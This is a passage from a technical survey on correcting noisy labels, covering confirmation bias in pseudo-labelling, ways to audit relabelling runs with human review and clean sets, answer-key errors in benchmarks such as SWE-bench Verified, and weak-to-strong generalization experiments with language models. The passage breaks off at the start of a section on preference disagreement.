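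Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, found the same unevenness in semi-supervised learning. They ran MixMatch, which DivideMix uses, on CIFAR-10 with 25 labelled images per class. The network recognised automobiles well from the start and kept improving on them, but its accuracy on dogs stayed low. When they cut the labelled images to 12 each for half of the classes, including dogs, accuracy on dogs fell during training.

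In their explanation, a class on which the first model is accurate gets good pseudo-labels and improves further, while a weak class gets bad ones, and training makes the network give the wrong answers more consistently. They treat pseudo-labels as noisy labels whose errors depend on the image. One term in their bound on the first model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so it is twice as large for a group with a quarter as many labels.

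To compare classes, they use a benefit ratio, which is the accuracy gained from pseudo-labels divided by the accuracy that true labels for all the data would have added. If a class goes from 60% to 75% with pseudo-labels and would reach 90% with true labels, the ratio is 0.5. If another falls from 40% to 35% and could have reached 80%, the ratio is about −0.13. The ratio can also be calculated for groups of people, which matters when a dataset covers some groups better than others. As remedies, they consider balancing the data and collecting more labels.

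Hard examples in a common class face a similar risk, but class counts don't show it. The black foxes might be 50 images among 1,000 foxes, so changing all of them would alter only 5% of the fox labels. Loss doesn't separate them from real errors either. When Chen and colleagues trained Robust LR on the original CIFAR-10 labels, the 50 images with the largest losses included both plain mistakes and images so unclear that nobody could tell which class was right. Fan and Li note the same problem with the stability score in TRACE, since correctly labelled images near a class boundary can also shift between layers. They say this is why the score only adjusts the weights.

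Grouping similar images and counting the changes within each group would reveal that every black fox had become a dog.

### How well the countermeasures work

Chen and colleagues removed the parts of Robust LR one at a time. The table shows CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%), averaged over the last ten epochs, with the stated share of labels redrawn at random.

| Version | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
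| Full method | 96.4 | 95.7 | 94.2 | 92.8 |
| One network instead of two | 95.6 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 79.9 |
| Either the label or the prediction, never a mixture | 96.2 | 95.6 | 94.1 | 23.9 |
| Same weight of 0.5 for every label | 92.7 | 80.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 |
| Only mild alterations of the images | 92.5 | 72.7 | 36.5 | 24.3 |

**Two networks.** The second network adds about a point at noise levels up to 80%, and 13 points at 90%. Its benefit depends on the two networks making different mistakes, and that difference shrinks during training. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits and found that with Co-teaching the two gradually converged. Once they converge, they select much the same examples and stop catching each other's errors.

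Their method, Co-teaching+, keeps the networks apart by finding the images on which they disagree and training only on those with small losses. The small-loss condition is necessary because training on all the disagreements did not cope with noisy labels. The method also leaves out images on which both networks agree, which are still useful for training. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100N from 55.5% to 57.9%, but with clean CIFAR-100 labels it lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 71.0%.

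A confidence gate accepts a correction only when the model is confident, so it blocks wrong corrections made with low confidence but not those made with high confidence. It works best early, because confirmation bias makes the model more confident in its wrong predictions as training goes on. In TRACE the gate added 0.24 points, and on CIFAR-100N most of the wrong pseudo-labels on images rated clean had high confidence.

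Relabelling can drift towards putting every image in a few classes. Arazo and colleagues tested two extra loss terms taken from joint optimisation, one that rewards confident predictions and one that penalises uneven class totals. With 500 labels, a strong confidence reward and a weak balance term gave an error of 84%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Strengthening the balance term reduced the error to 23%. With a more moderate confidence reward, the balance term reduced the error from 30% to 13%.

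These tests used classes of equal size, as the term assumes. The term can do harm when class sizes differ. With ten classes, one making up 1% of the images and the others 11% each, a model whose predictions had exactly the right proportions would still receive a penalty of about 0.14. It could avoid the penalty only by assigning a tenth of the images to the rare class. The term needs an estimate of the real proportions, and the given labels provide a poor one if annotators overuse some classes.

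Tanaka and colleagues needed a limit of 500 changes per epoch to make hard relabelling work as well as soft. Such a cap slows the labels' drift toward the model's mistakes and gives the network time to recover from a bad round. But over their 130 epochs of relabelling, it still allows 65,000 changes, more than the number of images. An overall cap also doesn't protect a rare class, whose labels could all change within one epoch. A cap per class is safer for rare classes. In the example with 100 rare images, a limit of 10% per class would keep at least 90 of the labels after the first round.

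In Chen and colleagues' test, mixing the given label into the training target made almost no difference until 90% of the labels were random. At that noise level, accuracy without the mixing peaked at 73.8% and then fell to 23.9%. The method for estimating which labels were clean had failed in some rounds, rating more than 95% of them as clean. Chen and colleagues think a better learning rate would have prevented the drop, so the mixing may have protected against a poorly chosen learning rate. A sudden jump in the share of labels rated clean is a sign that the estimation method has failed.

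Lin and colleagues instead treat the original label as the first in a series of corrections and average the series, so a single bad correction does less damage. Anyone relabelling a dataset can get part of this protection by storing the original labels in a separate column and comparing each new model's predictions with both columns. The fox that was relabelled as a dog then still shows up as a disagreement with its original label.

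None of these measures reveals an error that the model and the label share. Finding such errors requires a second opinion from a source that hasn't learned the annotators' mistakes. Features from a network trained on other data partly meet this need. On CIFAR-100N, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features did better than every correction method in Fan and Li's comparison. But that classifier still learned from the given labels, so it can repeat the majority's mistake on streetcars, most of which workers labelled as something else.

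## Checking the corrections against people and clean data

The number of labels changed in a relabelling run doesn't show how many of the changes were right. The model can't check the changes, because they are its own predictions. People have to check some of the labels, and a few hundred chosen at random are often enough to tell whether the run helped.

### Sampling the changed labels

Suppose a method changed 5,000 of the 50,000 labels in a dataset. The check has four steps:

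1. Draw 200 of the changed labels at random, not just the most confident or the strangest ones.
2. Show a reviewer each example with its old and new labels in random order, without revealing which one came from the model.
3. Let the reviewer choose either label, both or neither.
4. Divide the number of wrong old labels by 200 to get the precision of the run.

If the old label was wrong on 120 of the 200, the precision is 60%. The 95% margin is

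1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.068

or about 7 points either way.

A run with 60% precision can still leave the dataset no better. Suppose that the new label was right on 100 of those 120 examples and neither label was right on the other 20. Across all 5,000 changes, the run then repaired about 2,500 labels, spoiled 2,000 and swapped one wrong label for another 500 times. The net gain is 500 labels, or 10% of the changes, with a margin of

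1.96 × √((0.5 + 0.4 − 0.1²) / 200) = 0.13

The margin of error is larger than the gain, so the run may have done slight harm. Ruling that out would take about 350 reviewed labels in the same proportions.

This happens with real flags too. Northcutt and colleagues collected votes on flagged ImageNet images, as described in the first section. Judged by those votes, adopting every suggested label would have spoiled about 1,100 more labels than it fixed.

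### Sampling the labels that did not change

Wrong labels that the model agrees with never appear among the changes, so the reviewer also needs a random sample of the other 45,000 examples. Each unchanged label should appear next to an alternative, such as the model's next most probable class, so that the reviewer can't guess which labels were changed.

Suppose a reviewer finds that 12 of 200 unchanged labels are wrong. That is an error rate of 6%, with a margin of about 3 points, or roughly 2,700 errors among all the unchanged labels. This is more than the 2,500 wrong labels left among the changes. The run therefore found about 3,000 of 5,700 errors, or 53%. If the reviewer finds no errors in the 200 labels, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 675 labels.

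Many label errors can go unflagged. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review about one flagged and one unflagged ImageNet image from each class, and the experts found a label problem in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because 89% of the images were unflagged, including them raised the estimated share of problem labels from 6% to about 20%. The share of plainly wrong labels is lower, since more than half of the problems in unflagged images were pictures that fitted both the given label and the alternative. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found a much wider gap, with 81% of flagged benchmark items mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones.

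Reviewers also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter most when label errors are rare. A reviewer who rejects 5% of correct labels and accepts 5% of wrong ones would report an error rate of about 10% in a group where the true rate is 6%. Having the reviewer check a random group as well helps show how strict they are. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the better one. It rejected the label on 31.5% of flagged pairs but also on 18.4% of random ones. It confirmed 191 errors, while all three models that reviewed the pairs agreed on only 38.

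### How many labels to check

The margin formula assumes that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. An auditor who keeps checking until the result looks precise enough will report margins that are too narrow, because a run of lucky results can end the audit early. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, a method whose margin stays valid whenever the auditor stops.

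ATLAS divides the labels into groups, for example by given label and by the camera that took the picture. It uses the labels checked so far to predict each group's error rate, then usually draws the next label to check from a group that is large or has an uncertain error rate. It weights each result to correct for the uneven sampling, so poor predictions make the audit longer but don't bias it. The table shows how many labels each method needed to estimate the error rate to within 2 points, at 95.5% confidence. The wildlife dataset has 33,403 records from Kenya.

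| Method | Valid if the auditor stops early | Wildlife records | CIFAR-10N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary margin formula, true variance known | No | 1,481 | 1,434 |
| Serfling's inequality, a bound that needs no approximation | No | 4,154 | 4,332 |
| ATLAS, random order | Yes | 814 | 980 |
| ATLAS, choosing which group to check | Yes | 603 | 790 |

The advantage depends on the data. On ReImageNet, a set of re-examined ImageNet labels, the ordinary formula needed 748 labels and ATLAS 1,394.

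The same idea applies to a correction run, with changed and unchanged labels as the groups. The most efficient split gives each group a share of the checks proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. In the example above, that is 5,000 × 0.50 for the changed labels and 45,000 × 0.24 for the unchanged ones, so about four fifths of the checks should go to the unchanged labels.

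An overall error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. A diversity score calculated from the wildlife records helps determine conservation payments. Label errors inflated this score by 65%, from 4.94 with the expert-checked labels to 8.16 with the submitted ones. Labelling cattle as lions adds a rare species to the count, while confusing two common species changes the score little.

### Three ways to organise human review

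If the audit shows that automatic changes make too many correct labels wrong, people can decide the flagged cases instead. They can relabel every flagged case from scratch, choose between the original label and the model's, or vote.

Annotators who relabel images from scratch are not influenced by the original label or the model's, but one person's answer may not be accurate enough. In CIFAR-10N, labels from a single worker per image were wrong for 17–18% of images. If 60% of the flagged labels are wrong, relabelling at that error rate would cut the share to about 17%. If only 20% are wrong, the share would barely change. Flagged images are also probably harder than average, so workers may mislabel more of them.

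Choosing between two labels is faster. In *The Re-Label Method For Data-Centric Machine Learning*, Guo (2023) sends every disagreement to an annotator who sees both the model's label and the old one, then retrains the model and repeats. After two rounds, accuracy on a text classification task rose from 83.3% to 93.8%, and human evaluators rated 97.5% of the model's output correct, up from 88.0%. Guo doesn't compare this with annotators who can't see the model's label, so it's unclear whether seeing it contributed to the gain.

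Reviewers who are offered two labels can also easily miss that neither is correct. One ImageNet photograph labelled "tick" shows a camel spider, which the model classified as a scorpion, and the workers got it wrong. On the flagged images that both groups reviewed, workers chose the model's label 25% of the time and experts 18%, while experts chose "neither" more often. Workers therefore accepted too many of the model's corrections. They spent about 5 seconds on each image, compared with 67 for the experts.

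Collecting several votes reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If five annotators are each right 85% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. But annotators often make the same mistake, as with the black foxes, and then extra votes only make the wrong answer look more certain. Split votes also help identify ambiguous cases. At least three of five workers supported 1,428 ImageNet corrections, but all five agreed on only 468 of them.

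### When reviewers see the model's answer

People tend to accept a suggestion that looks plausible. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators, most of whom assigned themes to excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Without suggestions, the majority vote of five annotators included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. This rose to 81–87% when other annotators saw the proposals, whether or not they were told that the proposals came from AI. The suggestions didn't save the annotators time.

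GPT-4's suggestions also raised its measured performance. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against labels people chose unaided and 0.79 against labels people chose after seeing the suggestions, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases. These themes are matters of judgment, so some of the increase may come from annotators noticing things they would have missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes cases in which a language model caught remarks that people had overlooked.

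Tasks with a definite answer have the same problem. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of company emissions. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's rules. They corrected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the right value, and people with favourable views of AI missed more errors. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Since everyone saw a suggestion, the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without one.

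Other evidence is more reassuring. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators labelling hateful posts agreed with one another about equally well with model hints (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.59) and without them (0.57). But annotators can agree on wrong labels, and those who worked without hints had already labelled other posts with them. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that students corrected many wrong suggestions. The risk therefore varies with the task and the annotators, but nobody can tell from the finished labels how large it was.

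A simple safeguard is to record the reviewer's answer before revealing the model's, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* did. If the reviewer then changes their mind, both answers are kept.

### What a small clean set adds

A model's agreement with labels it has corrected is not evidence that they are right. Once its predictions have replaced every label it disagreed with, it agrees with 100% of the labels, whether its true accuracy is 95% or 60%. Training a new model on some of the corrected labels and testing it on the rest isn't much better, because the new model can learn the patterns in the first model's mistakes.

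A clean set avoids this circularity. It might consist of 1,000 randomly chosen examples that several people labelled without seeing the old label or the model's. Nobody should use these examples to train the model, choose its settings or tune the corrections. Researchers can then train one model on the original labels and another on the corrected labels, and compare them on the clean set.

Suppose one model is trained on the original labels and a second on the corrected labels, and both are tested on the same 1,000 clean examples. The second model is right on 40 examples that the first gets wrong, and the first is right on 20 that the second gets wrong. Only these 60 examples affect the comparison. The second model is 2 points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. This test can catch a failure that counting wrong labels misses. For example, CANOLA reduced the label errors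 in a set of medical scans but produced a worse classifier.

A random set of 1,000 examples will contain only about ten from a class that makes up 1% of the data. Relabelling tends to do the most damage to such rare classes, so the set needs extra examples of them and a separate accuracy figure for each class.

### Errors in test sets

Many projects treat the labels in their existing test set as clean. If a ten-class test set has 10% symmetric label noise, a model with 95% true accuracy scores about 85.6% by the formula given earlier, and a perfect model scores 90%. Symmetric noise shrinks the gaps between models' scores but keeps the models in the right order on average.

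Label errors that follow a pattern can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose another model is right on 99% of the correctly labelled images, and on the mislabelled ones it predicts the same wrong label half the time and the correct label the other half. Its true accuracy is 94.1%, slightly below the first model's 95%, but it also scores 94.1% on the noisy test and appears more than 8 points better.

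Northcutt and colleagues looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets, though for three of them they had to examine the whole dataset. Five workers voted on each flagged example they checked, except in AudioSet, for which the paper doesn't break down the votes.

| Dataset | Flagged examples checked | Confirmed as errors (%) | Estimated errors in the set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
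| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 20 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 26 | 5.85 |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 19 | 1.54 |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 54 | 5.83 |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 | 75 | 10.12 |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 88 | 1.09 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55 | 2.90 |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 73 | 3.90 |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90 | 1.35 |

On average, people confirmed that 51% of the flagged examples were mislabeled, and at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true error rates are higher because the 3.3% leaves out errors among unflagged examples.

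Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set, but it nearly reversed the ranking on the 1,428 images with a corrected label. On these images, NASNet-large ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. NASNet-large, being a large network, had presumably learned more of the annotators' habits. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the full test set if the share of images with corrected labels rose from 3% to 9%.

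That is weaker evidence for small models than it looks. A ResNet-50 helped select the images and proposed their corrected labels, which may favour some models over others. A similar reversal on CIFAR-10 is based on only 18 images. Still, the result shows that a model can score higher on noisy labels by repeating annotators' mistakes.

### When the answer key is wrong

As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent failures. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software and hidden tests check each fix. Three experts had reviewed each candidate task before the benchmark's release in 2024.

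OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one task's tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the task description never mentions, so a working solution that named the function differently would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining flawed tasks had other problems.

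About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no correct solution could pass them without outside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them drew on the software's release notes. OpenAI found signs that all the leading models it tested had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training, so a high score could reflect knowledge of the benchmark's answers.

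OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, compared with 200 for the automated review. The best model passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so even by the lower count it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes.

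Checking only a model's failures can't reveal that kind of error. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors on six benchmarks. The question or reference answer was at fault in 194 cases and the grading in 95, and the other 19 were real mistakes by the model.

On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, the physicists reviewed 98 questions on which the grader had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol. They found flaws in 86, which the researchers dropped, and the model's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the remaining 116. Removing 86 questions with a score of zero would by itself raise 47.3% to about 82%. Nobody reviewed the accepted answers in the same way, so a wrong answer that matched a wrong key would have stayed in. The audit gives strong evidence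 that the key was often wrong, but the new score is probably somewhat too high.

The same bias affects smaller audits. For *TalkTag* (2026), a system that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech, reviewers checked all 44 disagreements between the model and the reference labels without knowing which version was the model's. They accepted both versions in 20 cases and preferred the model's in 5. The other 643 test sentences weren't reviewed, so the review could only raise the model's score. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares two automated judges of text, has a better design. People reviewed the disputed items without seeing the benchmark's labels, and also reviewed a control sample on which both judges had matched the label.

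Errors also spread between benchmarks because developers build new tests from old ones. Land traced some wrong labels back to the datasets that later benchmarks had copied. One reward model, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels Land detected, compared with 38% for similar models, so it may have trained on the benchmark. Unusually high agreement with labels that people have shown to be wrong is a useful warning sign of such training, and checking for it requires keeping the original labels as well as the corrected ones.

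## Language models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

The physicists who audited benchmark answers could work out which were right, but few people could work out whether a program of a million lines is safe. If a reviewer rates such a program as safe and the model gives "safe" a low probability, training has to favour either the rating or the model's answer, as with the dog photograph labelled "fox". But the reviewer may be less able than the model, and there may be nobody who can produce a clean set.

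Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting a small language model stand in for the human supervisor. For each task they did the following:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on the true labels of half the data. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Record its predictions on the other half. These held-out predictions become the given labels.
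3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They then calculate how much of the distance between supervisor and ceiling the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In a later replication, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), the supervisor was 64.7% accurate on science questions, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%. The student recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 46%, whereas a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none.

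Burns and colleagues expected students to do better than that because a large pretrained model has already learned much of what the task needs. The labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. But the supervisor's errors depend on the example, so a student can learn them as a pattern.

### The confidence loss

To help the student resist those errors, Burns and colleagues add its own answer to the training target. Most of their text tasks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The loss is

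(1 − α) × cross-entropy to the weak label + α × cross-entropy to the student's own thresholded answer

The thresholded answer is "yes" if the student's probability of "yes" is above a threshold, and "no" otherwise. Over the first 20% of training, the weight α rises steadily from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and from 0 to 0.5 for the others.

Cross-entropy is minus the sum of each target probability times the logarithm of the predicted one. Because it is linear in the target, the two terms merge into a single cross-entropy with the target

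(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's answer

This is the hard bootstrapping mixture of Reed and colleagues, with β = 1 − α. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, so the student's own answer is "no".

| α | Target for "yes" | Derivative (prediction minus target) | Effect on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.50 | Rises towards 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.15 | Rises towards 0.35 |
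| 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.025 | Falls towards 0.175 |

Once α reaches 0.5, the target can't cross one half, however sure the supervisor is. With a threshold near one half, an example's label can then no longer overturn the student's answer, though labels on similar examples still can. The label can't overturn a wrong answer either, which is how confirmation bias starts.

The threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which stops the student from settling on a single answer. This works because Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets. The moving threshold made little difference for most pairs of models but a significant difference in a few settings. The method is only practical when there are few possible answers.

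### Results by task

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The table gives the share of the performance gap recovered.

| Task | Training on weak labels alone | With the remedy that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
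| Chess puzzles (finding the best move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | A chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next, which helped the largest students most |
| Reward modelling (predicting which chatbot reply people prefer) | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Training first on the text of the replies, ignoring the preferences: 10–20 points more |

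The increase to nearly 80% occurred with the widest gap between supervisor and student. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. The chain of models helped little on the text tasks and not at all on reward modelling. On chess, some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

Several standard treatments for noisy labels failed. Generalised cross-entropy, a loss designed to tolerate noise, did not improve on ordinary cross-entropy. Keeping only the examples on which the supervisor was most confident helped when about 60% of its labels were right, but stopped helping when around 70–80% were right.

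Burns and colleagues consulted the true labels many times while developing their methods, which could make the results look better than they should. They guarded against this by holding out the largest model and about half of the text datasets during development.

### Students that copy their supervisor's errors

In ordinary training, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. They did so even within a single pass through the data, before they could memorise labels by repetition. When the gap between models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during training. For the text tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked recovered 10 points more of the performance gap than stopping according to the weak labels, and 15 points more when the two models were far apart in size. With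 the confidence loss, the 15-point difference shrank to about 5, which suggests the loss reduced the copying.

Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit those errors. Small models' mistakes may be hard for a different model to reproduce.

To test this, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features and the student used them all, so the student could reproduce every mistake, and it barely improved on its supervisor. In another, they flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student then did much better than its labels, as expected for symmetric noise. When the labels contained both kinds of error, the student removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's,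 reaching roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the random flips.

Burns and colleagues also made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy by writing each one into its question. The recovered share fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. They think their main results may be too optimistic, because a model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say.

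A second reason for caution is that human answers to similar questions were probably in the students' pretraining data. An image experiment avoids this problem. AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled photographs to train a network that had never been trained on class labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student recovered 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling.

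A student that copies its weak supervisor does not necessarily lose what it had learned. On some of the text tasks, a linear classifier fitted to the student's last layer with true labels was 72% accurate before fine-tuning. After the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, a classifier fitted the same way was 78% accurate, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Fine-tuning on the weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the last layer, even though the student's own output was less accurate.

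### When a student should beat its teacher

Theorists have since tried to work out when this improvement happens. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, a 2025 paper, starts from an inequality by Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels after training, and ε is an error term. If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit is 0.08 and ε is negligible, the student's error is at most 0.12. The student's disagreement with the teacher then measures how much it improved on the teacher.

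With squared error, we can treat the truth, the teacher's labels and the student's predictions as three points. Suppose the student can represent the truth and learns the closest match to the teacher's labels that it can represent. If any average of two possible students is also a possible student, the angle at the student's point is at least 90 degrees. The student's squared distance from the truth is then smaller than the teacher's by at least the squared distance between student and teacher.

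*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) points out that such analyses usually ignore the dependence between student and teacher that training creates, and that they assume the student can represent the truth. Their guarantees therefore don't cover a student that disagrees with its teacher because it can't represent the right answer. The analyses also don't explain why the student usually has to be larger than the teacher.

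When there are several supervisors, their usefulness also depends on which of their errors the student can learn. If two supervisors are both 80% accurate, but one makes scattered errors and the other repeats a mistake that the student can easily learn, the first is more useful. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves for a simplified student that weighting supervisors by their own errors, without regard to which ones the student learns, can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting.

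More examples help random label errors cancel out, but they also help a student learn its teacher's errors. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained language models on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens of a teacher's output. Students larger than their teacher beat it only when the data was limited. With enough data, their error rose again until it matched the teacher's.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also studies the number of teacher-labelled examples, using the same kind of model for teacher and student and training the student to convergence. This setting rules out greater capacity, stronger regularisation and early stopping, the usual explanations for a student outperforming its teacher. When the student is given more capacity, both its size and the number of examples matter.

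Other analyses support those usual explanations in particular settings. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can compensate for a teacher with too little regularisation. They also show that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and rely on its own pretraining for the hard ones. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse small image networks and find that, with plentiful data, the student corrects labels early in training but can lose the benefit if trained for too long. Ordinary networks can likewise predict the right class before they memorise a wrong label.

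### Replications with open models

Lang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the open language model Qwen-14B as the student. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense questions (CosmosQA). The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Weak labels alone | Confidence loss | Selective method | Ceiling |
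|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases and made almost no difference in a fifth. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, it left the student less accurate than its supervisor. The student had barely improved on its supervisor's labels there, so its own answers were probably too inaccurate to be worth reinforcing.

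The selective method trains on the student's answer only where the student is probably right. Lang and colleagues first train the student to predict whether it can answer a question, using other datasets with true labels. If the predicted chance of a correct answer exceeds 80%, the student's own answer becomes the label. Otherwise the method keeps the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, performance fell by 0.7 to 2.5 points without the student's answers and by 0.3 to 0.7 points without the adjustment.

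This rule is better than trusting every confident answer, but it needs true labels for related questions. In the hardest case, it recovered only 15% of the gap.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) filters the labels by the supervisor's confidence to lower their error rate. Burns and colleagues had found little benefit from such filtering once the supervisor was reasonably accurate. The filter's value probably depends on how many examples remain and whether the supervisor is less confident in its wrong labels.

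The approach also works for longer answers. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao et al., 2025) found that training on worked solutions from weaker models improved stronger models on a range of reasoning tasks. Weak rewards are harder to learn from. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards and rewards that only approximate correctness. The Llama base model mostly failed to learn under these conditions, and needed both further pretraining on the subject and fine-tuning on written-out reasoning to do well under all three.

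### Letting the supervisor choose

Instead of fixing a weight for the model's answer, one can ask the supervisor to compare it with the original label. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, did this for maths problems, database queries and instructions, where the "label" is a whole written answer. A small model wrote the original answers, and a second small model, trained to compare answers, acted as judge. Each round works like this:

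1. Split the dataset in half and train one large model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the judge to choose between the old answer and the new one.
4. Replace the old answers that lost, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the updated dataset.

This improved the model in all four simulated settings. The usual alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same comparisons to adjust the model itself and brought little or no improvement. When the comparisons were unreliable, DPO needed a strong penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, and that penalty also kept the model from unlearning the errors in the original answers.

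The judge was unreliable, but performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced answers without using it. How accurate the judge must be depends on how often the new answers are better than the old ones, so their argument that the dataset improves whenever the judge picks the better answer more than half the time does not always hold. Suppose the new answer is right and the old one wrong in 250 cases, and the reverse holds in 150. A judge that is right 70% of the time accepts 175 improvements and 45 mistakes. If the new answers were better in only 100 cases and worse in 300, the same judge would accept 70 improvements and 90 mistakes. It would have to be right more than 75% of the time for the dataset to improve.

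A smaller test used human workers, who had one or two minutes to write an answer to each of 1,000 instructions. Other comparisons allowed them 30 to 60 seconds. One person explained "random forest" as a forest missing from maps, and a worker replaced this with the model's description of a machine learning method. In each round, workers chose the model's answer with at least moderate confidence for more than 20% of the questions. They chose it less often in the second round, perhaps because the model's answers had become harder to judge.

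### Disagreement over preferences

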